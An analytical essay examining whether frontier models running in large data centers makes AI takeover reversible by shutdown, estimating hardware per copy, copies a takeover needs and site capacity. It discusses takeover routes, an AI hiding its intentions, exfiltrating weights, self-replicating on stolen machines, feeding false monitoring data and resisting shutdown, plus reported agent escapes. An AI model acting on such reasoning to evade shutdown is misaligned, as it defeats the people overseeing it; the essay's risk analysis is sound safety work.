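# How much protection against AI takeover comes from frontier models running in large data centers

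## The argument and the steps it depends on

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, run in data centers, which are large buildings full of specialized computers. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google own or rent these data centers, and users reach the models over the internet. Some people find this reassuring because they think that if an AI system escaped human control, its operators or a government could find the buildings and cut the power. Critics answer that a dangerous system might already be running somewhere else, or might do its damage before anyone cut the power. Both sides are concerned with a takeover, in which AI systems gain control that humans cannot reverse, so if a safeguard fails once, there may be no chance to use it again.

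### Weights, accelerators and copies

An AI model consists mainly of a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them. The program turns a user's text into numbers, repeatedly multiplies these by the weights, and turns the result into a reply. Developers set the weights through training, in which they feed the model large amounts of text and other data and keep adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Running the finished model to produce output is called serving, or inference. Training and inference both use accelerators, specialized chips that perform many multiplications at once, such as GPUs (graphics processing units) and Google's TPUs (tensor processing units).

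A copy is one running instance of a model working on its own stream of tasks. A developer with one weights file and enough accelerators can run thousands of copies at once. Cutting the power to a rack of accelerators ends the copies on that rack, but the weights remain on storage drives, where anyone with access can duplicate them. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can start the model again. For open-weight models, whose developers publish the file, that means anyone who can afford the hardware.

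Frontier models are too big to run on phones. To answer at a useful speed, a computer must keep the weights in fast working memory and read through a large share of them for every word or so of output. A model with a trillion weights at one byte each (an illustrative size) would fill a terabyte, roughly a hundred times the working memory of a good phone. Engineers therefore split such a model across several accelerator chips joined by very fast links, because the chips pass intermediate results to one another at every step. Home computers could in principle share the work over ordinary internet connections, but they would spend nearly all their time waiting for data. A chatbot app on a phone sends text to a data center and displays the reply.

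A model's footprint is the least hardware on which it runs at a useful speed, and it is far smaller than the hardware that trained the model. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 on a 2024 iPad Pro would take several hundred thousand years. But an AI that had escaped its developer would not need to train anything. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), points out that because running a model takes far less computing power than training it, a model can run in many places that could never have trained it, and those places are smaller and harder to spot.

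### The reassuring argument

Elon Musk gave the clearest version of the argument in an April 2023 interview with Tucker Carlson, weeks after calling for a halt to AI development (Fortune, *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called 'TruthGPT'*, 2023). In The Daily Wire's transcript, Musk predicts that "heavy duty" AI will run in a limited number of "service centers", each with something like 100,000 powerful computers working together. "It's not going to be in your laptop or your phone," he says. He adds that the centers would give off enough heat to be found from space. When Carlson raised the idea of blowing up server farms, Musk thought it unnecessary because "you can just cut the power." He said a government could also cut the network connection.

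Musk was describing a contingency plan he wanted governments to make, and did not claim that one existed. When Carlson asked what would trip the switch, Musk gave the example of administrator passwords that suddenly stop working, then admitted he had no precise answer.

Donald Trump has offered a looser version of the argument. In September 2026 he said that "we" would "always have something to stop them", but he did not mention data centers. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) counters that companies can turn off individual servers, but strong AI systems run across many machines, so "there's no single plug to pull." Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, takes a position somewhere in between. According to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), he told the BBC that most AI labs have ways of pulling the plug on their systems and that lawmakers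 may need to require them.

There is a stronger argument than the ones these men made. Andy Masley, who writes about data centers and is himself worried about advanced AI, says frontier training happens at "maybe a dozen specific data center campuses". He is counting training sites, and he does not offer the number as a reason to trust an off switch. The companies that own such campuses can stop a model by ending the session, ordering the servers to shut down through their management interface, or sending someone in to open the breakers. If the owner had lost control of the building, the state could use force. A bank or ministry that no longer trusts a model can also withdraw the model's authority to approve loans or issue orders, even if a copy still runs somewhere.

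In online debates about AI safety, supporters of this argument have proposed a policy based on it. Governments would regulate and track every cluster able to host a dangerous model. Investigators who traced an attack to particular racks could then identify the model responsible and bar it from every data center under human control. The policy requires countries to share data, and it becomes less effective as better hardware lets models run on fewer accelerators, because a cluster of ten is much easier to hide than a cluster of thousands.

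In his 2025 Understanding AI essay, *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Timothy B. Lee argues that a rogue AI would begin with "a massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations, and that humans could always ask other, nearly as capable AI models for advice. Readers sometimes take him to be making the data center argument, but neither point depends on where the AI runs, so evidence about data centers has little bearing on his case.

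### Seven steps

To get from a fact about hardware to a conclusion about safety, the data-center argument needs seven claims.

1. One copy of a frontier model needs large, specialized hardware.
2. A takeover needs many copies working at once.
3. An AI therefore cannot run unnoticed elsewhere. Its agents (copies that carry out tasks with software tools) could not form a rogue deployment, one that runs without human knowledge or permission, on machines outside the known data centers.
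4. The sites that serve the model are few and known. These include the sites for internal use, meaning the developer's use of its own models for research, engineering and operations, often before public release.
5. People would notice the danger and decide to act in time.
6. The switch-off would work: the order would reach the right machines and they would stop.
7. Switching off would end the harm.

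The claims about hardware per copy and number of copies (steps 1 and 2) matter only because they support the claim that an AI cannot hide (step 3). A rogue deployment must conceal the hardware for one copy multiplied by the number of copies. As a made-up example, ten thousand copies at ten accelerators each would need a hundred thousand accelerators, which nobody could assemble quietly. If ten copies were enough, they would need only a hundred accelerators, which a customer might rent under a false name. When each copy needs a lot of hardware, every location is conspicuous. If each copy needed little, even a large number of copies could scatter over thousands of ordinary machines, as criminal malware does today, and only the total would be conspicuous.

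Step 3 could hold without steps 1 and 2, which support it, for instance if governments tracked every accelerator in the world. It could also fail with both in place if a government chose to shelter the AI. The final calculation therefore counts only steps 3 to 7 separately, and all five must hold. Shutting down every known site would do little about copies on hidden machines, and even a complete inventory of sites would not help much if nobody ordered a shutdown.

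If each of these five steps has a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five hold is about 59% (0.9⁵). The 90% is illustrative, since nobody has measured these probabilities, but it shows that a conclusion can be much less likely than any of the steps it depends on. Raising the total to 90% would require about 98% for each step. If one step has a 50% chance and the other four stay at 90%, the total falls to 33%.

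If the five steps tended to hold or fail together rather than independently, the combined figure could rise as high as 90%. If their failures never overlapped, it could fall to 50%. Both limits take the 90% for each step as fixed, but an opponent that picks its moment can lower all five at once. Colgan and colleagues make this point about the responses open to a developer or a government. In their view, an adversarial system would try to make several of those responses fail together, by deceiving or coercing the people in charge or by feeding them false monitoring data.

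The remaining 41% is the chance that shutdown fails to protect anyone once an AI has made a serious takeover attempt. It is not the overall chance of a takeover, because it doesn't account for whether an AI would make the attempt or whether the attempt would fail for other reasons.

### The timing condition

Several of the steps are really claims about speed. Let the clock start when an AI first does something dangerous. The stopping time is the time people need to detect the danger, plus the time to decide what to do, plus the time to carry out the shutdown. Two other processes run against it. One is copying: the AI gets its weights out and starts running on hardware that its operators do not control. The other is harm that nobody can undo. Switching off protects people only if

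detection time + decision time + execution time < the shorter of copying time and time to irreversible harm.

Colgan and colleagues state most of the half of the argument about copying in a footnote. They write that if a system can re-establish itself at other facilities faster than people can detect it and issue a shutdown order, shutting it down is unlikely to work. They limit their analysis to systems that could not re-establish themselves quickly.

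Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) address the harm half of the argument in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, where they break intervention into detecting, understanding, deciding and intervening. They argue that once harmful outputs have spread into other systems, stopping the source may prevent further damage without undoing the earlier consequences. They consider shutdown a practical and effective safeguard for a model on known infrastructure, and they note that automated limits can act on a warning sign before anyone understands the problem. But they object that the simple argument assumes people can spot the danger in time, trace it to machines within reach, and interrupt it without creating a worse hazard.

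OpenAI's new procedure, as Axios describes it, tells responders to pause a suspicious agent's activity unless they can identify the alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. Suppose, for illustration, that detection takes a day, the decision takes those 30 minutes, and the shutdown takes an hour, for a total stopping time of 25.5 hours. An AI that could set itself up elsewhere in 12 hours would do so before the shutdown, even with a quick decision and a working switch. Eliminating the decision time would save only half an hour, but detecting the danger within ten hours would bring the stopping time under 12 hours. If the AI can't copy itself elsewhere, the stopping time only has to be shorter than the time the AI needs to cause harm, and a day may be ample against a plan that takes months.

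The condition also explains why the 59% is only a rough guide. We can't say what acting "in time" (step 5) means without knowing how fast the AI could move elsewhere (step 3) and how fast it could do lasting damage (step 7). A slow shutdown may be enough if the AI is slow, but if it is fast, even a shutdown that works flawlessly may come too late.

### The first replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the argument in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that today's most powerful AIs run in corporate data centers and that turning off a phone does nothing to them. But they argue that these data centers earn money, and "it's hard to get companies to turn off their revenue streams". They also claim that when companies saw AIs planning to steal their own weights, the companies dismissed each case by saying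 that the AI was too incompetent to succeed or that the test was contrived.

Their second point is that an AI more intelligent than any human would have good reason to wait and hide its intentions. Its code could already be running elsewhere when its operators first noticed an escape attempt, perhaps in a rogue state's data center or as much smaller, more efficient copies on stolen computers.

The charge that companies ignore problems is partly out of date. After OpenAI's agents escaped their controls and compromised the Hugging Face platform in 2026, the company overhauled its response system and set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", Axios reported. That is some evidence against the charge, though a company gives up less by writing a procedure than by switching off a product that millions of people pay for. The stealth point is harder to answer, but it applies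 only to a system far more capable than its monitors, and it doesn't settle how many machines the escaped copies would need. The smaller copies on stolen computers would also have to remain dangerous, which Yudkowsky and Soares assume without argument.

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, was prompted by a meeting at Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, where officials asked its author that question. The essay sets aside whether an AI would want to resist shutdown and identifies six properties that make a system hard to switch off, a quality it calls "un-unpluggability". Each property is relevant to a different part of the data-center argument.

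| Property | How it obstructs a shutdown | Claim it threatens |
|---|---|---|
| Rapidity | The system gains power faster than people can react | People decide in time (5) |
| Imperceptibility | People miss the gain in power, or the harmful aim behind it | People notice (5) |
| Robustness | Spare parts of the system keep running when one part stops | Sites are few (4); the switch works (6) |
| Dependence | People would lose something they value | People decide to act (5) |
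| Defence | The system can retaliate, or deter an attempt by threatening to | The switch works (6); the harm ends (7) |
| Expansionism | The system replicates or grows | The AI cannot run elsewhere (3) |

The properties come in degrees, and the essay's author holds that enough of any one of them can make a system very hard to unplug. Engineers already build in some of them on purpose. Redundancy, for example, is good practice in large software services, and teams plan how to keep a service running if someone cuts the power to some of its machines. The author expects dependence to cause trouble first, perhaps as much through emotional attachment to AI companions as through economic need, and thinks the capacities for concealment, defence and self-replication are more likely to arrive with later, more capable systems. The author thinks faster ways of shutting down servers or data centers "may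 be a minor palliative" for rapidity, but that the real remedy is to build cautiously beforehand.

The essay provides limited evidence. It argues by analogy with pandemics, wildfires, invasive species, banks too big to fail and computer viruses, and it contains no estimate of how far any AI system has the six properties. The computer virus analogy matters most to the data-center argument and is also the weakest. A computer virus spreads because it is tiny and will run on almost any machine it reaches. The essay counts the world's many networked computers as resources that a replicating AI could use, but very few of them could run a frontier model at a useful speed. How few depends on the hardware that a single copy requires.

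## The hardware one copy of a frontier model needs

Companies build sites on the scale Musk described mainly to train models and serve millions of users at once. A single copy needs far less hardware, and the amount depends mostly on memory.

### The memory rule

The accelerators that run a model have to hold its weights in fast memory, so a short sum gives the minimum:

memory needed = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

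Parameters are the individual weights. Each one takes two bytes at 16 bits, one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4 bits. Using fewer bits, called quantization, saves memory but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which loses some accuracy. Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text the model is handling, so that the program doesn't have to recompute them each time it adds another token.

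Mistral Large 4, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, has 1.05 trillion parameters (Mistral, 2026), so its weights should take about 1,050 GB at 8 bits per parameter and 525 GB at 4 bits. The actual 4-bit file is larger, at about 610 GB according to Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026), because engineers rarely compress every part of a model equally. For example, a 4-bit version of a smaller Mistral model on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face keeps the attention layers (which relate tokens to each other) and a few layers at either end at 8 bits.

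Large 4 uses a mixture-of-experts design. For each token, the program picks a few of the model's many specialized blocks and computes with about 52 billion parameters, or 5% of the total. The model therefore needs little computation for its size, but the design doesn't reduce memory much because different tokens use different blocks and all of them have to be ready.

Working memory grows with the length of the text. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a memory calculator for Mistral's previous flagship, gives a figure of 352 KB per token. At that rate, a text of 8,000 tokens would take under 3 GB, but the million tokens that Large 4 can accept would take about 350 GB, a third as much as the 8-bit weights.

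### One server, one rack or one desktop

A common type of AI server holds eight accelerators. With Nvidia's H200 chip, which has 141 GB of memory, the server has 1,128 GB. That is probably too little to run the 8-bit version of Large 4 in practice. If all of that memory were usable, the weights would leave 78 GB free, enough for around 210,000 tokens of text at ApX's rate. But ApX counts only nine-tenths of a chip's memory as usable, which would leave 1,015 GB, less than the weights alone.

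The 4-bit version fits easily. *Mistral Large 4* (Lautier) reports that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run it, and four B200s have 768 GB of memory in total. Eight H200s draw up to 5.6 kilowatts, less than many home chargers for electric cars, so no satellite would detect the heat from one such server, though one might detect the heat from Musk's service centers.

Nvidia's NVL72 is at the other end, a single rack that links 72 accelerators with very fast connections. If each chip has the B200's 192 GB, the rack holds about 13,800 GB, enough for thirteen copies of Large 4's 8-bit weights. With a tenth of the memory reserved, it could instead run a single model of roughly 12 trillion parameters.

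A compressed version of Large 4 also runs on a desktop computer. Spider's Web reports that a Hugging Face team got about 15 tokens a second from one Apple machine with an M3 Ultra processor and 512 GB of memory. The official 4-bit file is too large for that machine, so the team must have used a more heavily compressed one. Volunteers have compressed the model to roughly 300 GB, at about 2 bits per parameter. The machine can reach this speed because a mixture-of-experts model reads only some of its parameters for each token. The M3 Ultra can read about 800 GB from memory each second, so reading all 300 GB for every token would limit it to fewer than three tokens a second.

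Fifteen tokens a second comes to about 1.3 million a day, which is enough for one person's chatbot but slow for an agent doing long technical work. Lautier notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much ability the heaviest compression destroys. Even with milder compression, Mistral reported that its earlier Large 3 performed worse at 4 bits once the text passed 64,000 tokens, and it told users to go back to the 8-bit weights for longer work. An AI carrying out a long plan would often work with texts that long, so to be fully capable it would need more than the smallest hardware that can load the model.

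Most of this hardware is also needed just to run the first copy. Once a server has loaded the weights, further copies can share them, and each adds only its own working memory until the chips reach their processing limit.

So Large 4 supports half of step 1. Running it well takes specialized chips that few households own, but the whole installation could fit in a well-cooled cupboard.

### How big the closed models are

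Large 4 isn't one of the strongest models in the world, and the companies that make those, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, don't publish the models' sizes. The best estimate in Epoch AI's data is that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters as of June 2023, and the same table leaves the size of every later closed model blank. GPT-4's weights would fill thirteen H200s at 8 bits per parameter, or seven at 4 bits. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, a closed model from September 2025, is a partial exception to the secrecy, since Epoch AI lists it as being on the scale of one trillion parameters.

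Open-weight models offer another clue to how much hardware a frontier model needs. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists their sizes and their scores on the Intelligence Index, a composite of tests from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. The memory and chip figures below come from applying the rule to those sizes. They cover only the weights, so a working system needs somewhat more.

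| Model | Index score | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Weights at 8 bits | B200 chips at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro (Xiaomi) | 46 | 1.0 trillion | 500 GB | 1,000 GB | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 45 | 753 billion | 377 GB | 753 GB | 4 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 44 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 2,800 GB | 15 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash (Z.ai) | 42 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 320 GB | 2 |
| Mistral Large 4 (preview) | 38 | 1.05 trillion | 525 GB | 1,050 GB | 6 |
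| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36 | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 1,600 GB | 9 |

Size is a poor guide to ability in this list. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as MiMo-V2.6-Pro but scores two points lower, and GLM-5.3-Flash scores higher than Large 4 with less than a third of the parameters. The closed models' higher scores therefore don't show that they are enormous, though they could be. Even a model four times the size of Kimi K3 would fit in a single NVL72 rack at 8 bits. A fair guess is that one copy of a leading closed model needs between one eight-chip server and one rack. Developers use far more hardware because they have many customers and want fast replies.

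Earlier guesses were higher. In online debates around the time of GPT-4, one defender of the data-center argument estimated that the models of the day needed about 128 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that human-level performance would need perhaps 1,000. Each H100 has 80 GB of memory, so 128 of them could hold five copies of GPT-4's weights at 8 bits, if the 1.8 trillion parameter figure is right.

### What shrinks the footprint and what enlarges it

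Lowering precision is the simplest of four ways to reduce the hardware needed for a fixed level of ability. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the size of the weights to about a quarter. *Mistral Large 3 675B Instruct 2512*, a guide from the makers of the popular serving program vLLM, shows the effect of going from 8 bits to 4, listing eight H200s for the 8-bit version and four B200s for the 4-bit version. But engineers can halve the precision only a few times, because they can't go below one bit per parameter without discarding some parameters.

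Part of the saving in vLLM's example comes from chips with more memory. Spheron, a company that rents out accelerators, lists 80 GB for the H100, 141 GB for the H200 and 192 GB for the B200, so holding a model of a given size takes less than half as many B200s as H100s.

Distillation trains a small model to imitate the output of a larger one. In September 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B, with 33 billion parameters, scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard graduate-level science questions. The following January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a version of the same size, trained on the output of its much larger R1, that scored 62%. By July 2025, better training had brought another model of about this size, LG's EXAONE 4.0, to 74%, one point below OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The best score for models of about this size therefore rose 27 percentage points in ten months with no increase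 in memory. All these scores are from Epoch AI's table.

Developers can use the same advances to build larger, more capable models instead of smaller ones. Mistral's flagship went from 675 billion parameters in December 2025 to 1.05 trillion eleven months later. Processing longer texts also takes more working memory. The hardware needed for a given level of ability can therefore fall while the hardware needed for the newest model rises.

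### Four trends that measure different things

Price, training efficiency, the delay before other models catch up, and memory requirements all change at different rates. A fall in AI prices or a narrowing open-weight gap therefore doesn't measure how fast the hardware needed to run a model is shrinking, though people often cite them as if it did.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 5 to 10 times a year for frontier models. Epoch AI measured a drop of more than 10 times in the price per token at equal performance between April 2023 and March 2025, with large differences between tasks. Prices can fall without reducing the hardware one copy needs, for reasons such as competition between sellers, cheaper chips, and designs that compute with fewer parameters per token. For example, in tests by the UK's AI Security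 Institute, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task on hacking problems where Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model of similar skill, cost $12.50. Yet DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and needs at least nine B200s at 8 bits.

**Training efficiency.** Epoch has estimated that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level halves about every eight months, a gain of 2.8 times a year. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed that the gain was about 4 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists both figures and a third from Gundlach and colleagues, who put algorithmic progress at about 3 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues derived their figure from the prices of running open models, after dividing out cheaper hardware, so it isn't directly comparable with the other two. Training efficiency matters here mainly because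 it lets more organizations build a model of a given strength.

The **delay** is the time it takes open-weight models, or models that run on home equipment, to match what frontier models could do earlier. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in its October 2025 estimate. The gap in May was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Four months may understate the lag, since 8 points is also the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

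The fullest public test of hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AISI published in July 2026. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In the simulated attack, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. It warns that the result doesn't carry over to other skills and doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the sudden gains that closed models made in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on hacking skills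 at 6 to 7 months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the strongest open model.

Such figures measure the time since a closed model first reached the open model's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June 2026 GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Intelligence Index when the best closed model scored 60. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model on hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

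The consumer-hardware lag is more informative about hardware needs than the open-weight lag, which is a poor guide because the leading open models still need a server or more. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models matching the frontier from 6 to 12 months earlier. Its researchers cautioned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

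A more recent pair of scores fits that range. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash, which Epoch AI identifies as a hosted model with 35 billion parameters, scored 144.9 on Epoch's index in February 2026. Eleven months earlier, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the field with 144.6. Qwen's margin of error runs from 141 to 151, so it might really match a model from late 2024 or one from late 2025. At 4 bits per parameter, Qwen's weights take about 18 GB and fit on a 32 GB gaming card.

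The hardware one copy needs depends directly on memory, but there is no agreed estimate of how fast the memory needed for a given level of performance falls each year. Comparing models with similar scores gives a rough rate. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31% on GPQA Diamond. A year later, Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 36%. It also ranked slightly above GPT-4 on LMArena, which ranks models by users' votes. If GPT-4 really had 1.8 trillion parameters, the number needed for that performance fell about 67-fold in a year.

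That is probably close to an upper limit, because the size of GPT-4 is an unconfirmed estimate and developers had barely begun to reduce models' memory needs in 2023. In a talk published by AI Engineer (2026), Ahmad Osman predicted more cautiously that a new model with GLM-5.2's abilities would run on one 32 GB gaming card within about 18 months. If GLM-5.2 is about as large as its successor GLM-5.3, its weights take roughly 377 GB at 4 bits, and his forecast implies that memory needs will shrink about fivefold a year. Osman called his estimate conservative.

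### From a rack to a server

Suppose the hardware needed for a fixed ability falls by a factor of f each year. After t years, a model that first needed N chips needs N/fᵗ. Setting this equal to a smaller number n and solving for t gives

years = ln(N/n) / ln(f)

If a model needs a full rack of 72 chips today and the requirement falls threefold a year, the model would fit on a single eight-chip server in two years, after a ninefold reduction, and on one chip in nearly four years.

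| Yearly reduction (f) | 72 chips to 8 | 8 chips to 1 | 72 chips to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 years | 3.0 years | 6.2 years |
| 3 | 2.0 years | 1.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 5 | 1.4 years | 1.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 | 1.0 years | 0.9 years | 1.9 years |

The threefold rate is borrowed from Gundlach and colleagues' estimate for algorithmic efficiency. They measured efficiency through prices, and a mixture-of-experts model can become much cheaper to run without needing less memory, which suggests a lower f. The Gemma comparison suggests a much higher f, though part of that gain may come from small models doing better on tests than in real work. Some of the past reduction in memory also came from steps that engineers can't repeat indefinitely, such as storing each weight in fewer bits.

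The starting point is just as uncertain, because nobody outside the companies knows how many chips (N) a leading model needs. At a threefold reduction per year, overestimating N by a factor of three makes the estimated time a year too long. If the best closed models are about the size of the best open ones, the reduction from a rack to a server has already happened.

### The frontier moves too

Optimists accept that a given level of ability will need less hardware over time, but argue that the frontier will keep advancing. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If that continued for the two years in the example, the newest models would be about 28 points ahead of today's best model by the time it could fit on one server. For comparison, GPT-5 scored 24 points higher than the original GPT-4. An escaped copy of the older model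 would face defenders using much stronger models, each of which might still need a rack or more.

This reply works best if a takeover is a contest that the strongest system usually wins. It works less well if some fixed level of skill is dangerous in itself, such as the ability to break into most corporate networks, because the amount of hardware needed for any fixed skill keeps falling whatever happens at the frontier. An AI that copied itself out of a data center could also run a compressed version of itself that is less capable but needs less hardware, although distilling a smaller model would also require training hardware.

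It also isn't certain that frontier models will stay large. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro leads the open models in the Intelligence Index comparison, and its 8-bit weights would fit on a single server with eight B200s. If the leading closed models have similar designs, even the strongest model might need only one server per copy. The data-center argument would then depend mostly on step 2, the claim that a takeover needs many copies at once.

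## How many copies a takeover would need and how many one site can run

Whether a takeover needs many copies, as step 2 claims, depends on how the AI would gain power. It could act as a large workforce, use a few copies with one decisive skill, or work through people who already hold power. Across these routes, the hardware needed ranges from a fraction of one rack to more than any existing site can supply.

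### Routes to power

The workforce route fits step 2 best. A single copy of an AI about as able as a clever person would be little more dangerous than that person, but a developer can run as many copies as its chips allow, day and night. In online debates about AI safety, people who take this route seriously point out that the machines used to train an AI could afterwards run an enormous number of copies of it. A 2022 estimate was that they could run several hundred million copies of the first human-level AI for about a year. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company could use 6% of its computing to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human. Each copy would think 50 times as fast as a person.

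METR, a research organization that tests what AI agents can do on their own, published a threat model in 2024 for "rogue replication", in which a population of AI copies grows outside human control. It discusses a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents, or the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. METR's researchers disagreed about whether a rogue population would reach it. The threshold is a judgment, since nobody has measured how much computing a takeover needs. The disagreement matters most for the takeover route that relies on a large AI workforce, because a population that stalled at a few hundred chips could still run enough copies to hack or persuade.

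Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that one decisive skill could be enough for a takeover. Timothy B. Lee's Understanding AI essay quotes their "best wild guess" that a superintelligent AI would need less than a week to work out the secrets of DNA. They think it could then design new forms of life, including self-replicating factories that served its own purposes. If they are right, the number of copies hardly matters, because a hundred copies on one rack would do nearly 17,000 hours of work in that week and the factories would do the remaining work.

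Lee replies that living things are too complex for anyone to predict from theory, so even a superintelligent AI would have to run experiments, which are slow and often fail. He sees the same problem in wars and elections. Chess programs can beat any human because both players see the whole board and start with equal pieces, and neither is true of a conflict between an AI and a government. The disagreement depends mainly on how far skill can replace experiments and resources. Lee's objection also weakens the workforce route, since a million copies waiting for the same cell culture to grow would finish only slightly sooner than a hundred. It applies less to skills that an AI can practice entirely on computers, such as breaking into corporate networks.

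Lee uses the scientists of the Second World War to show the limits of intelligence, and they also illustrate the third route. Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win, but none gained much political power, because only governments could pay for enriching uranium and intercepting German messages. Lee concludes that intelligence alone doesn't bring power. But Szilard, who commanded nobody, helped to start one of the largest projects of the war by co-writing the 1939 letter, signed by Albert Einstein, that alerted Franklin Roosevelt to the possibility of an atomic bomb.

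An AI that advised a president or a general could have that kind of influence with a single copy. The person who relied on it would supply the machines and might stop others from switching them off. Lee doubts that an AI could reliably steer a whole electorate. Steering one person who trusts it would be easier, though other officials could still resist that person's orders.

An AI could also take these routes one after another. A few copies that were good at hacking could break into a data center and start a workforce there. Step 2 is therefore true of the workforce route, but a takeover could begin without one.

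### The capacity of one site

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts Colossus 2, a site in Tennessee run by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at about 946 megawatts (MW) of IT power, the power available to the computing hardware, excluding cooling. The city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. In November 2026 Colossus 2 ranked second by power, behind the New Carlisle site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, which had about 1,037 MW. But chips differ in how much computing they do per watt, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* still described Colossus 2 as the largest by computing capacity that month.

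A rough count of the copies that a site can run is

copies = site power ÷ power per rack × copies per rack

Nvidia's 72-chip NVL72 rack draws about 130 kW, so 946 MW would power about 7,300 racks. If each rack ran 100 copies, the site would run about 730,000 copies. The rack count is consistent with Epoch AI's projection that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. That works out to about 150 H100-equivalents per rack, or two per chip, which is reasonable for chips a generation newer than the H100.

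One way to check the assumption of 100 copies per rack is to see whether they would fit in memory. Such a rack has about 12,400 GB of usable memory. After one shared set of Mistral Large 4's 8-bit weights, the rest would hold about 32 million tokens of text at ApX's rate, enough for 100 copies working on 320,000 tokens each. The number of copies that fit depends heavily on the length of the texts and the size of the model.

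| Case | Copies per rack | Copies at the site |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumption | 100 | 730,000 |
| Large 4, texts of 100,000 tokens | 320 | 2.3 million |
| Large 4, texts of a million tokens | 32 | 230,000 |
| A model of 12 trillion parameters, texts of 100,000 tokens | 12 | 87,000 |
| Starting assumption, half the racks busy with training | 100 | 360,000 |

Uncertainty in the power figure matters less. Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, which would put the starting case between 520,000 and a million copies. The 946 MW is also the hardware's maximum draw, and a site doesn't always run at full capacity.

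Processing speed could also limit the number of copies, but a rack is probably fast enough to run 100. Epoch AI made what it called a speculative estimate that OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models in 2025 and generated about 19 trillion tokens a day. At the same rate per H100-equivalent, a rack in Colossus 2 would produce about 69,000 tokens a second, enough to run more than 1,000 copies at 50 tokens a second. A rack running agents would produce fewer tokens because long texts slow the chips down.

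Epoch AI then asked how many human workers 19 trillion tokens would equal. It tried two conversions:

- People think at about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day.
- On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for a working day.

Combining the two gave a median of 7 million "digital workers", with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Scaled up to Colossus 2, the median would be 16 million.

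That is far more than 730,000 because a copy and a worker are different units. A copy that wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. That is the work of 18 people by the thinking-speed conversion, but only about half a person by the METR conversion at the end that assumes the most tokens per worker. So 730,000 copies could do the work of anywhere from 390,000 to 13 million people, but only on tasks the model can do. Epoch AI made the same reservation about its figure of 7 million.

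Even the low cases in the table exceed what a leading developer is known to use for its own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* says over 30,000. At 100 copies per rack, 30,000 agents would fill 300 racks and draw 39 MW, about 4% of the power of Colossus 2. This is a rough comparison because Anthropic has other platforms and millions of outside users, and agents spend part of their time waiting for programs to finish.

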